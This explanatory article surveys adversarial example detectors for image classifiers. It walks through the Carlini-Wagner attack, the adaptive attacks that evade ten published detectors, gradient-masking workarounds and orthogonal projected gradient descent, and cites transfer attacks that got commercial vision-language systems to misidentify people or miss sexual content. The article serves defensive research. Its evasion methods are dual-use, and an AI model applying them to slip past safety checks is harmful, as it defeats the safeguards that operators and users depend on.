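# Detecting adversarial examples as a defence: the assumption of an intrinsic difference and why it fails

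## What an adversarial detector does and why detection looks easier than correct classification

An adversarial detector is a test for inputs that someone has altered to fool a machine-learning model. It works alongside the model or as part of it, and accepts or rejects each input. Most of the research concerns image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model mistake a dog for a truck. Detectors became popular around 2017, after several attempts to make models classify such inputs correctly had failed, and researchers still publish new ones. Detectors rely on the assumption that altered inputs differ from ordinary ones in some measurable way that the attacker cannot remove.

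### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which take an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel (three numbers per pixel if the image is in colour). The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets any negative result to zero. The outputs of the inner layers are called inner activations. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

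A clean input is one that nobody has tampered with, such as an ordinary test image. An attacker makes an adversarial example by slightly changing a clean input so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, though a person should still see the same thing. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, include this condition in their definition by treating the human annotator as a second classifier, whose answer must stay the same while the machine's changes. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

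Random noise of the same size usually does no harm, so attackers calculate the change. A neural network is differentiable, which means that an attacker with access to it can work out, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method, an early and simple attack, moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

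x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Iterative versions take many smaller steps. The attack that Carlini and Wagner use in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) is slower and stronger. It searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.

One explanation for why invisible changes matter is that they add up. If each of 3,072 small changes raises a neuron's total by only 0.001, the total rises by about 3. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) credits this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues. It also reports that Tanay and Griffin disputed it, having constructed classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. People were therefore building detectors in 2017 while the cause of adversarial examples was still in dispute.

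### What counts as a small change

The distance between a clean input and the adversarial example made from it is the distortion, and the largest distortion an experiment allows is the perturbation budget, ε. The two most common measures of distance are L2 and L∞. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If black is 0 and white is 1, and an attacker changes one pixel by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the L2 distortion is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, which is 0.04 in this example.

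The two measures can disagree badly. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a small colour image by 8/255, a common limit, gives an L∞ distortion of only 0.031 but an L2 distortion of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel of a greyscale image white gives a distortion of 1 under both. A third measure, L0, counts the altered pixels. All three stand in for human perception, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, tested their defence under all three because the field had not agreed on which was best.

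Research on adversarial examples often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and a standard network labels 99.4% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, and the best accuracy in 2017 was about 95%. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually divided into 1,000 classes. Experiments on MNIST take little compute, but their results are a poor guide to the other datasets. Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on MNIST alone, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 give some idea of why the harder datasets are so vulnerable. Their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed a mean L2 distortion of only 0.169. If that distortion were spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, each would change by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255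 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### From input to verdict

A detector computes something about the input, which this literature calls a feature. It condenses the feature into a single number, the score, and compares the score with a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold are rejected as adversarial, and the rest go through. (Some detectors run the other way, with low scores counting as suspicious; nothing depends on this.)

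The detector in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) makes a simplified copy of each image, for instance by cutting each colour channel from 256 levels to 32, or by replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. The classifier then labels both the original and the copy. A clean picture of a truck should still look like a truck once simplified, but a finely tuned perturbation may not survive. The feature is the pair of predictions, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, from 0 (identical predictions) to 2 (complete confidence in two different classes).

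In a toy example with three classes (truck, dog and cat), the classifier might give a clean image probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 and its simplified copy 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, for a score of 0.10. It might give an adversarial example 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and its simplified copy 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, for a score of 1.4. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the system would accept the clean image and reject the adversarial one. In practice they use several kinds of simplification and keep the largest score. They set the threshold using only clean images, at a level that no more than 5% of them exceed.

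Most other detectors have the same structure but use a different feature. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, give the raw pixels to a second neural network and use its output as the score. Metzen and colleagues also use a second network, but give it the classifier's hidden activations. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimate how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new input in the classifier's last hidden layer.

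### Two kinds of error

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every input has a perfect true positive rate.

Raising the threshold flags fewer clean images but misses more adversarial examples. Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and four adversarial examples score 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.9. A threshold of 0.35 catches all the adversarial examples but also flags one of the four clean images. A threshold of 1.0 flags no clean images but misses half the adversarial examples. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

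Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) interpret this area as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. In the toy data that holds for 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the area is 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%. The area doesn't show which threshold to use, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that it is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other, as attacks usually are.

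Here is how the detector of Xu and colleagues did on the three datasets, against eleven attacks whose design took no account of it.

| Dataset | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

The true positive rates count only the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. The detection threshold depends on the dataset. On MNIST, simplifying a clean image changes the prediction so little that a score of 0.003 is enough to flag an input. Clean images from the colour datasets can score above 1, so the threshold there has to be more than halfway up the scale.

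### Why detection looked like the easier problem

Researchers first responded to adversarial examples by trying to classify them correctly. One method, adversarial training, adds them to the training data with their proper labels. It took a lot of computation, and early versions protected mainly against the attacks included in training. Another, defensive distillation, trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced. As a side effect, this hides the gradients that attackers follow. It looked very effective until Carlini and Wagner broke it with a modified attack. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and that because of this difficulty recent work had turned to detecting them.

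That verdict was a little too sweeping. A stronger form of adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues introduced the same year, made networks considerably more robust, and Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls adversarial training the only empirical defence to have held up over time. But progress was slow. Five years later, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 4/255 was still only about 79% without extra training data. This gave people a reason to look for a way around the problem.

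Detection looked easier than correct classification, partly because a detector chooses between only two answers, while a classifier chooses among ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. This argument is weak by itself, because a detector is also a classifier, often a neural network, and nothing suggests that networks are vulnerable because they have many classes. A better argument is that a system with a detector never has to recover the right label. Given an altered picture of a dog, a robust classifier must answer "dog", while a system with a detector may either answer "dog" or reject the picture. Any classifier that is robust within some budget already meets this looser requirement without rejecting anything, so robust detection cannot be harder than robust classification at the same budget. How much easier it is remained unclear, and most people seem to have assumed that the gap was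 large.

Detectors were also attractive in practice because they can usually be added to a model already in service. Metzen and colleagues freeze the classifier's weights and train only the small network attached to it. Meng and Chen go further, with a system that reads only the classifier's final output and needs only clean images for training. However, one of the two methods in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) retrains the whole classifier with an additional class for adversarial inputs.

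Some researchers also describe what a system could do after its detector rejects an input. Metzen and colleagues suggest that an alarm in a semi-autonomous machine could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that returns to its base. They also point out that an attacker who probes an online service will often fail many times before succeeding, and that an operator who notices the failures can shut the attacker out. This point seems to me to be missing from most of the other proposals.

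Their detector flagged between 20% and 25% of the failed attempts, well above its false alarm rate on clean images. Each false alarm rejects a legitimate input or takes up somebody's time.

### The weak and the strong form of the assumption

All of this assumes that adversarial examples differ detectably from ordinary inputs. Grosse and colleagues made the boldest case for such a difference. They wrote that earlier defences had led to an arms race with attackers, but that the race was not inevitable, because adversarial examples must "by definition" differ statistically from the data on which a model performs well. Their proof is by contradiction. If adversarial examples followed the distribution that the classifier had learned, the classifier would label them correctly.

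Feinman and colleagues start from the idea that natural images occupy only a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel patterns. Moving along the manifold can turn an image of one real object into an image of another. An adversarial perturbation does not change the object shown, so their intuition is that it must push the image off the manifold.

The reductio proves less than it appears to, because an input can come from the clean distribution and still get the wrong label. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked is 91.5% accurate, so it mislabels 8.5% of clean test images. Adversarial examples as a group must differ from clean inputs as a group, because the classifier mislabels a far larger share of them. But they could in principle look just like the clean images that it mislabels without any attack. A detector would then have to recognise the classifier's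 ordinary mistakes, which is close to the problem of building a better classifier. The manifold argument is an intuition about where perturbations move inputs, and Feinman and colleagues present it as an assumption.

The claim that "adversarial examples are different" has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that when a known attack is run on many clean inputs, the scores of its outputs tend to differ from those of the clean inputs. The strong form covers every input within the budget. If S is the score, τ the threshold and d the distance, it requires that a clean input x of class y has S(x) ≤ τ, and that every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε that the classifier assigns to a class other than y has S(x′) > τ.

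A defence needs the strong form, and the argument is short. Suppose the strong form fails for some clean image because one altered version, within the budget, fools the classifier and scores below the threshold. The system accepts that version and returns the wrong label. It makes no difference how many other altered versions it would have caught, because the attacker chooses which one to send. Tramèr builds the same requirement into his definition of robustness: a system with a detector is robust on an input only if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every permitted alteration. The share of inputs that pass this test is the robust accuracy with detection. (An attacker still has to find the fatal version, so a defence might survive if the search were hard enough.)

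Experiments with a fixed list of attacks test the weak form. An attack algorithm typically returns one altered version of a picture, but for a CIFAR-10 image a budget of 8/255 allows roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, because each of the image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels.

Detection results for one attack algorithm also do not carry over reliably to another. At a single threshold on CIFAR-10, the detector of Xu and colleagues caught every successful example from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack but only 21% of those from the older fast gradient sign method. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on fast gradient sign images with ε = 0.03. It recognised 99.97% of new images made with the same ε, but only 0.3% when they reduced ε to 0.01. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only existing methods of making adversarial examples, and they concede in a footnote that later optimisation-based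 attacks get past their approach.

Carlini and Wagner named and tested the assumption that adversarial examples have intrinsic differences from natural images. They took ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded every one with attacks designed for that detector. One case shows how a difference can be real without being intrinsic. Hendrycks and Gimpel had broken images down into component patterns and found that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the patterns that vary least across the dataset. Carlini and Wagner found the same thing on MNIST and traced it to the border of the images. Clean digits sit in a black frame whose pixels are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks happen to make those pixels slightly brighter. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where there is no such frame, Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an area under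 the ROC curve of 92.8% against an iterative attack, but Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference with their own attack.

Some recent work still relies on the assumption despite this criticism. Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, base a new detector on the intrinsic dimensionality of a model's gradients, roughly the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe them. They report a "distinct and consistent difference" between natural and adversarial data, and detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 against several attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. Detection rates against specific attacks are evidence for the weak form of the assumption.

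## How a detector is tested: attackers who do not know of it and attackers who do

Testing the strong form of the assumption means searching for altered inputs that fool the classifier and still get past the detector. The result depends on what the attacker knows about the detector and how well they search. Several detectors that looked excellent in one test caught almost nothing in another.

### Three attackers

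Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against three attackers. The oblivious attacker does not know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. The adaptive attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, including every trained weight, and designs an attack to beat both at once. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. In the first version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner called full access "white-box" and limited knowledge "black-box", and both names remain common.

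If a detector misses the oblivious attacker's images, it will miss them from any attacker, so there is little point in testing further. If it withstands the adaptive attacker, it will also withstand the limited-knowledge attacker, who has less to work with. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for a detector that catches the oblivious attacker's images but fails against the adaptive attacker.

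Catching an oblivious attacker is weak evidence that a detector works, because ordinary attacks leave avoidable traces. The brightened border pixels on MNIST are one example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two more. An attack that minimises distortion stops beside the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise can restore the classifier's original answer. An attack that maximises the classifier's error within a fixed limit on distortion makes the classifier abnormally confident. Both traces are easy to detect, but an attacker who knows of the check can avoid them. Tramèr and colleagues write that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard" and recommend moving results against such attackers to an appendix.

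Even so, six of the ten detectors in the 2017 study did significantly worse against the oblivious attacker than their designers had believed.

### The attack on a plain classifier

The adaptive test extends an attack on a classifier alone, which comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Given a clean image x and a wrong class t, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

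‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second is a loss that measures how far the classifier is from answering t:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. Suppose the attacker wants the answer "dog", and the logits are 3 for truck and 1 for dog. The loss is then 3 − 1 = 2. Once the dog logit exceeds the truck logit, the difference is negative and the classifier answers "dog".

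The number κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as the target is ahead. After that the search only reduces the distortion, so the classifier barely misclassifies the resulting image. With κ = 5, the search keeps widening the lead until it reaches 5 logits, which makes "dog" about 148 times as probable as the next most probable class (e⁵ ≈ 148). High-confidence examples need more distortion, but they are more likely to work on a model that the attacker could not inspect.

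The constant c sets how heavily the attack weighs the loss against distortion. If c is too small, the best solution leaves the image nearly unchanged and the classifier still labels it correctly. If c is too large, the search moves towards the wrong class but does little to limit distortion. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but it produced worse images. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failed attack and lowering it after a successful one. When they compared different losses, they tried 20 values of c, running 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each.

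The loss uses logits because probabilities change too unevenly. Near a clean image the network is almost certain of its answer, so a small change to the image barely changes the target's probability. For one loss based on probabilities, the average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the clean image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end of the search.

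The choice of loss had a big effect on the results. When Carlini and Wagner aimed at whichever wrong class was hardest to reach, they found adversarial examples for only 24% of MNIST images using a loss based on the target's probability, but for all of them using one based on logits. Anyone who tried only the first loss might have concluded that an undefended network was fairly robust.

### Adding the detector to the attack

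An adaptive attacker has to meet two demands at once. The classifier must answer t, and the detector's score S(x′) must stay at or below its threshold τ. The simplest approach is to add a penalty for being caught:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), with ℓ₂(x′) = max(S(x′) − τ, 0)

The penalty falls to zero once the detector accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner used a version of this against the density detector of Feinman and colleagues, setting the penalty so that the altered image had to look at least as typical as the median training image. They first fooled the classifier while ignoring the detector, then started from that result and tried to fool the detector as well. Splitting the attack into two stages let them use a different c in each.

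Their other approach merges the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". It suits a detector that is itself a neural network, with an output D(x) that is positive when it judges x to be adversarial. If there are N ordinary classes, the combined function G has N + 1 outputs:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ (where n = N)

Suppose the logits are 3 for truck, 4 for dog and 1 for cat, so the classifier already gives the wrong answer, "dog". If D is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6, the highest score. If the attacker can lower D to −0.5, the extra class gets only 0.5 × 4 = 2, and "dog" has the highest score. (This works only if the largest logit is positive, as it usually is.) The attacker now runs the original attack, changed only by replacing Z with G. In the first case the loss is 6 − 4 = 2, so the search continues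 even though the classifier already answers "dog". In the second case the loss has reached its minimum for κ = 0, the classifier answers "dog", and the detector does not flag the image.

Many other functions have the same winners. Carlini and Wagner chose this one because it is mostly linear, so a single value of c can work throughout the search.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The classifier computes the score x₁ + 4·x₂ and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. The clean point (1, 0) has a score of 1, so the classifier answers "A". A detector flags any input with |x₂| above 0.1, perhaps because x₂ is close to zero in almost all clean data.

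An oblivious attacker takes the shortest route from (1, 0) to the line x₁ + 4·x₂ = 0, where the classifier's answer changes. This route has length 1/√(1² + 4²) ≈ 0.243 and ends at about (0.941, −0.235). The attacker has to go slightly past the line to get the answer "B". Most of the movement is in x₂, because the classifier is four times as sensitive to it as to x₁. The detector flags the result.

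The attack's success also depends on c. With c = 0.05, the minimum of the attacker's objective lies at (0.975, −0.1), where the score is still 0.575, so the attack fails. The minimum reaches the line only when c is at least 2/17, or about 0.118.

An adaptive attacker moves x₂ only as far as −0.1, which the detector still accepts. That lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. The attacker must make up the rest by lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.4. The attack ends at (0.4, −0.1) and has length √(0.6² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.608.

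In a test with the oblivious attacker, this detector catches every attack on the point. An attacker who knows of the detector can still succeed, but must move the point by at least 0.608 instead of 0.243, about 2.5 times as far. The detector therefore protects the point if the attacker may move it by at most 0.5, but not if the limit is 0.7.

On real images, an attacker can usually add more distortion to evade a detector and still keep the change small. Attacking the undefended CIFAR-10 network required a distortion of 0.169. If a detector multiplied that by 2.5, the distortion would still be only about 0.42, or roughly two brightness steps per value if the attacker spread it evenly.

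### When the search fails

A successful attack shows that the detector can be evaded on that input, but a failed attack is harder to interpret, because there may be no adversarial example that evades the detector, or the search may have been poor.

A poor search for adversarial examples can make a detector look more robust than it is, as happened with the second detector of Feinman and colleagues. This detector runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off (dropout) and flags inputs on which the outputs vary. Carlini and Wagner first put its measure of variation into G in the obvious way, and the detector still caught 60% of their images. They traced the failure to the same unevenness as before, which arose here because the detector computes its measure from probabilities. They then dropped G, sampled several fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons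 switched off, and minimised the average of the ordinary logit loss over all of them. If every copy classifies an image as t with high confidence, there is no variation left to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

### The 2017 tally

Carlini and Wagner set no fixed limit on the distortion of their adaptive attacks, so they compared the ten detectors by how much each increased the mean distortion of a successful attack. Five detectors did not increase robustness, and three increased it slightly, by about a third at most. They report that the remaining two helped only on simple datasets.

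That summary slightly understates how well the dropout detector worked. On CIFAR-10 it made the distortion an attack needed about five times larger, though the altered images still looked unchanged to a person. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break.

Carlini and Wagner also held their own attacks to a demanding standard. In the first version of the paper, they allow the defender a false positive rate as high as 50% and require the attack to bring the true positive rate down to 50%, which is no better than guessing. They estimate that a real defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, which makes a detector much easier to evade.

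### Gradient masking

All of these attacks follow gradients, so a defence can stop them by making the gradients useless, even if the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it often happens by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways the design of a defence can cause it, and a remedy for each.

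Some defences include an operation that gives the attacker no useful gradient. If a system rounds each colour from 256 levels to 32, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the network with the rounding but calculate the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. This approximation is good enough over many steps because the rounded image looks much like the original.

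Other defences are random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the gradient from the next. The attacker averages the gradients over many runs. A third group repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into another, which makes the gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can often avoid differentiating through this loop by rewriting the problem in terms of a different variable.

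Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to resist an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. Most of the nine defences try to classify adversarial examples correctly, but one was a detector, and it failed even against an oblivious attacker who used high-confidence examples.

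Their list of warning signs is useful for detectors too. Something is wrong with the search if a single-step attack does better than an iterative one, or if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with access. Random guessing within the budget should not find adversarial examples that gradient descent misses, and more attacks should succeed as the budget grows. With no limit on distortion, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker could then replace the image with a clean picture of something else.

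### Later re-evaluations

Designers soon began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, and circumvented every one without needing new techniques. In their own tests, many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence or minimised a loss that did not match the attacker's goal.

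One of the thirteen has a separate detector for each class, and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high score. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that it would withstand their attacks. Its designers had attacked it by fooling the classifier and then raising the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But if the classifier predicts "dog", only the dog detector's score matters, and their attack might use the allowed perturbation to raise the cat detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, fooling the classifier and then the matching detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

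Another detector's designers tested it with an attack that added up four loss terms with hardly any weighting between them. Gradient descent probably could not reduce all four at once. Their code also left out a standard step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues got past this detector with a simple search along the straight line between a clean image and a confidently misclassified version of it.

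They also recommend a more general method, in which the attacker picks a clean image from another class and alters x until its inner activations match those of that image. A detector that uses only those activations should then detect nothing unusual.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random, but they report on every defence they selected. A few defences kept some robustness, though in each case the attacks got stronger results than the designers' own. Tramèr and colleagues warn against making any of these attacks a standard test, because one can always build a weak defence that blocks a particular attack.

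*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) examines a problem specific to detectors. When an attacker minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector, the search may push one far lower than necessary and never reduce the other enough. For example, it might produce an image that easily passes the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly. The right weighting is hard to guess and may change during the search.

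The two gradients can also conflict. In the two-dimensional example, the oblivious attack ended at (0.941, −0.235), a point the detector flags. The obvious way to avoid detection is to raise x₂ to −0.1, but this brings the score back up to 0.541, and the classifier outputs "A" again. The next step towards "B" lowers x₂ and sets off the detector. The two directions are 166 degrees apart, so each step undoes most of the one before.

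Bryniarski and colleagues solve this by removing from each step the part that would affect the other loss. In the example, the attacker then moves along the line where the score is zero, lowering x₁ by 4 for every 1 that x₂ rises. This leads to (0.4, −0.1), the smallest attack that the detector accepts. A simpler version of their method targets only the classifier until the classifier gives the wrong answer, and then only the detector.

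They tried both versions on three published detectors and only the more complex version on a fourth, which was slow to run. The table gives the better result for each detector. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose and the detector accepts the image. The budget is an L∞ distance, and "FPR" is the detector's false positive rate.

| Detector | Success rate in the original paper | New attack, ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | New attack, ε = 0.031, 5% FPR | New attack, ε = 0.031, 50% FPR |
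|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (weaknesses planted to lure attackers) | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (a second network reads the activations) | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (compares two classifiers) | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis (looks for disturbed relations between pixels) | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The steganalysis result is the least certain of the four, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original final stage. For the honeypot and dense-layer detectors, the designers confirmed that the new images evaded detection.

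Some designers now report attacks that beat their own detectors. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) found that about 57% of adversarial examples within an L∞ budget of 8/255 got past their new CIFAR-10 detector, at a false positive rate of about 5.5%. With an L2 budget of 3, about 96% did. Part of the gap may be due to the larger budget, since the L∞ budget allows an L2 distance of at most about 1.74. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks on the detector itself for its final evaluation. Such figures are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone may find a better attack.

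### Whether attackers could know so much

The adaptive test gives the attacker the trained weights of the classifier and its detector, which real attackers seldom have. Carlini and Wagner defended the test in 2016 on the grounds that attackers can often succeed without the weights. An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers can train a substitute model on those inputs and answers, then make adversarial examples for the substitute. These often fool the real model too, which is called transfer.

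In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested how well adversarial examples transfer between networks defended by detectors. In one experiment they split the MNIST training data in half and trained a defended network on each half, one for the attacker and one for the defender. Both networks used the defence of Grosse and colleagues, which adds an extra class for adversarial examples. Examples made for the attacker's network fooled the defender's 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.3.

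With full access, a distortion of 2.26 had been enough. Nearly all of the extra distortion needed here comes from the attacker not having the weights. The same experiment on undefended networks also gave a success rate of 98%, with a distortion of 5.1, so the defence added only 4%.

This attacker was still well informed, with the same network architecture and similar training data. Attacks transfer less reliably when the two models differ more. Tramèr and colleagues write that transfer attacks are often weak in practice and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time.

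Attacks on commercial systems have nonetheless worked without inside knowledge. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images using only publicly available models and showed them to commercial AI systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. These results show that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to prevent attacks, though the attacks were not designed to evade adversarial detectors.

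Athalye and colleagues suggest that in any convincing test, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. A defender who keeps the weights secret can reasonably report results for such an attacker as well. But secrecy does not make the strong form of the assumption true, because it only makes the inputs that violate it harder to find.

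## Detectors trained on examples of attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to treat detection as an ordinary classification problem. The defender runs an attack on a large set of clean images, labels the results "adversarial" and the originals "clean", and trains a model to tell them apart. The defender doesn't have to specify the difference in advance, because training is supposed to find it. Three groups proposed detectors of this kind in 2017 and reported good results. Carlini and Wagner re-tested all three.

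### Three designs

Grosse and colleagues build the detector into the classifier. They first train a classifier in the usual way and attack it. Then they train a new one on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial images, with one extra class for all adversarial images, whatever they show. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the new classifier misclassified about 0.5% of clean images as adversarial.

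Grosse and colleagues used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). JSMA alters only a few pixels, at each step choosing the one that does most to produce the wrong answer. The new classifier flagged more than 99.7% of the fast gradient sign images and 84% of the JSMA images. They made these test images by attacking the new classifier itself, so the test was adaptive to some degree, but both attacks are weak. The results were worse on a collection of Android programs, where the attacker disguises malware as harmless software. JSMA still succeeded there, though it had to change up to 5.8 features of a program instead of 2.3.

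Gong and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to label images as clean or adversarial from their raw pixels. They report an accuracy of over 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In what they call a second-round attack, they took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again with the same kind of attack, this time aimed at the detector. The detector still flagged all of them, and Gong and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are difficult to disguise from it.

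This attack was probably just a poor one. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount. The detector had learned to recognise images altered in exactly that way, so adding the same kind of noise again is unlikely to hide the first change.

Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small network that branches off an inner layer of the classifier. For most attacks it worked best in the middle of the classifier, where the activations already describe fairly abstract features but still record where in the image each feature is. They trained a detector for each attack and tested it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detectors were more than 90% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Many of these attacks changed no pixel value by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps, and Metzen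 and colleagues were surprised that such small changes could be detected so well.

### The re-test

Carlini and Wagner confirmed that all three designs detect simple attacks almost perfectly. They then switched to their own, stronger attack, still without trying to evade the detectors. On MNIST, the first two designs still worked when trained on examples of the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, those two designs caught 70% of the adversarial images only if they also flagged 40% of the clean ones. Carlini and Wagner remark that neither design claimed to work on CIFAR-10. That isn't quite right, because the figure of over 99% from Gong and colleagues includes that dataset.

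The third design did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner found it very hard to train. They tried several optimisers, settings and starting points, and the figures below are for the best detector they obtained.

| Detector | Simple attacks | Stronger attack, oblivious | Mean L2 distortion, undefended → adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues (extra class) | nearly 100% | 98.5% on MNIST; 70% on CIFAR-10 at 40% false positives | 2.05 → 2.26 (MNIST) |
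| Gong and colleagues (separate network) | nearly 100% | 98% on MNIST; 70% on CIFAR-10 at 40% false positives | 2.05 → 2.31 (MNIST) |
| Metzen and colleagues (inner layers) | 99% | 81% on CIFAR-10 at 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |

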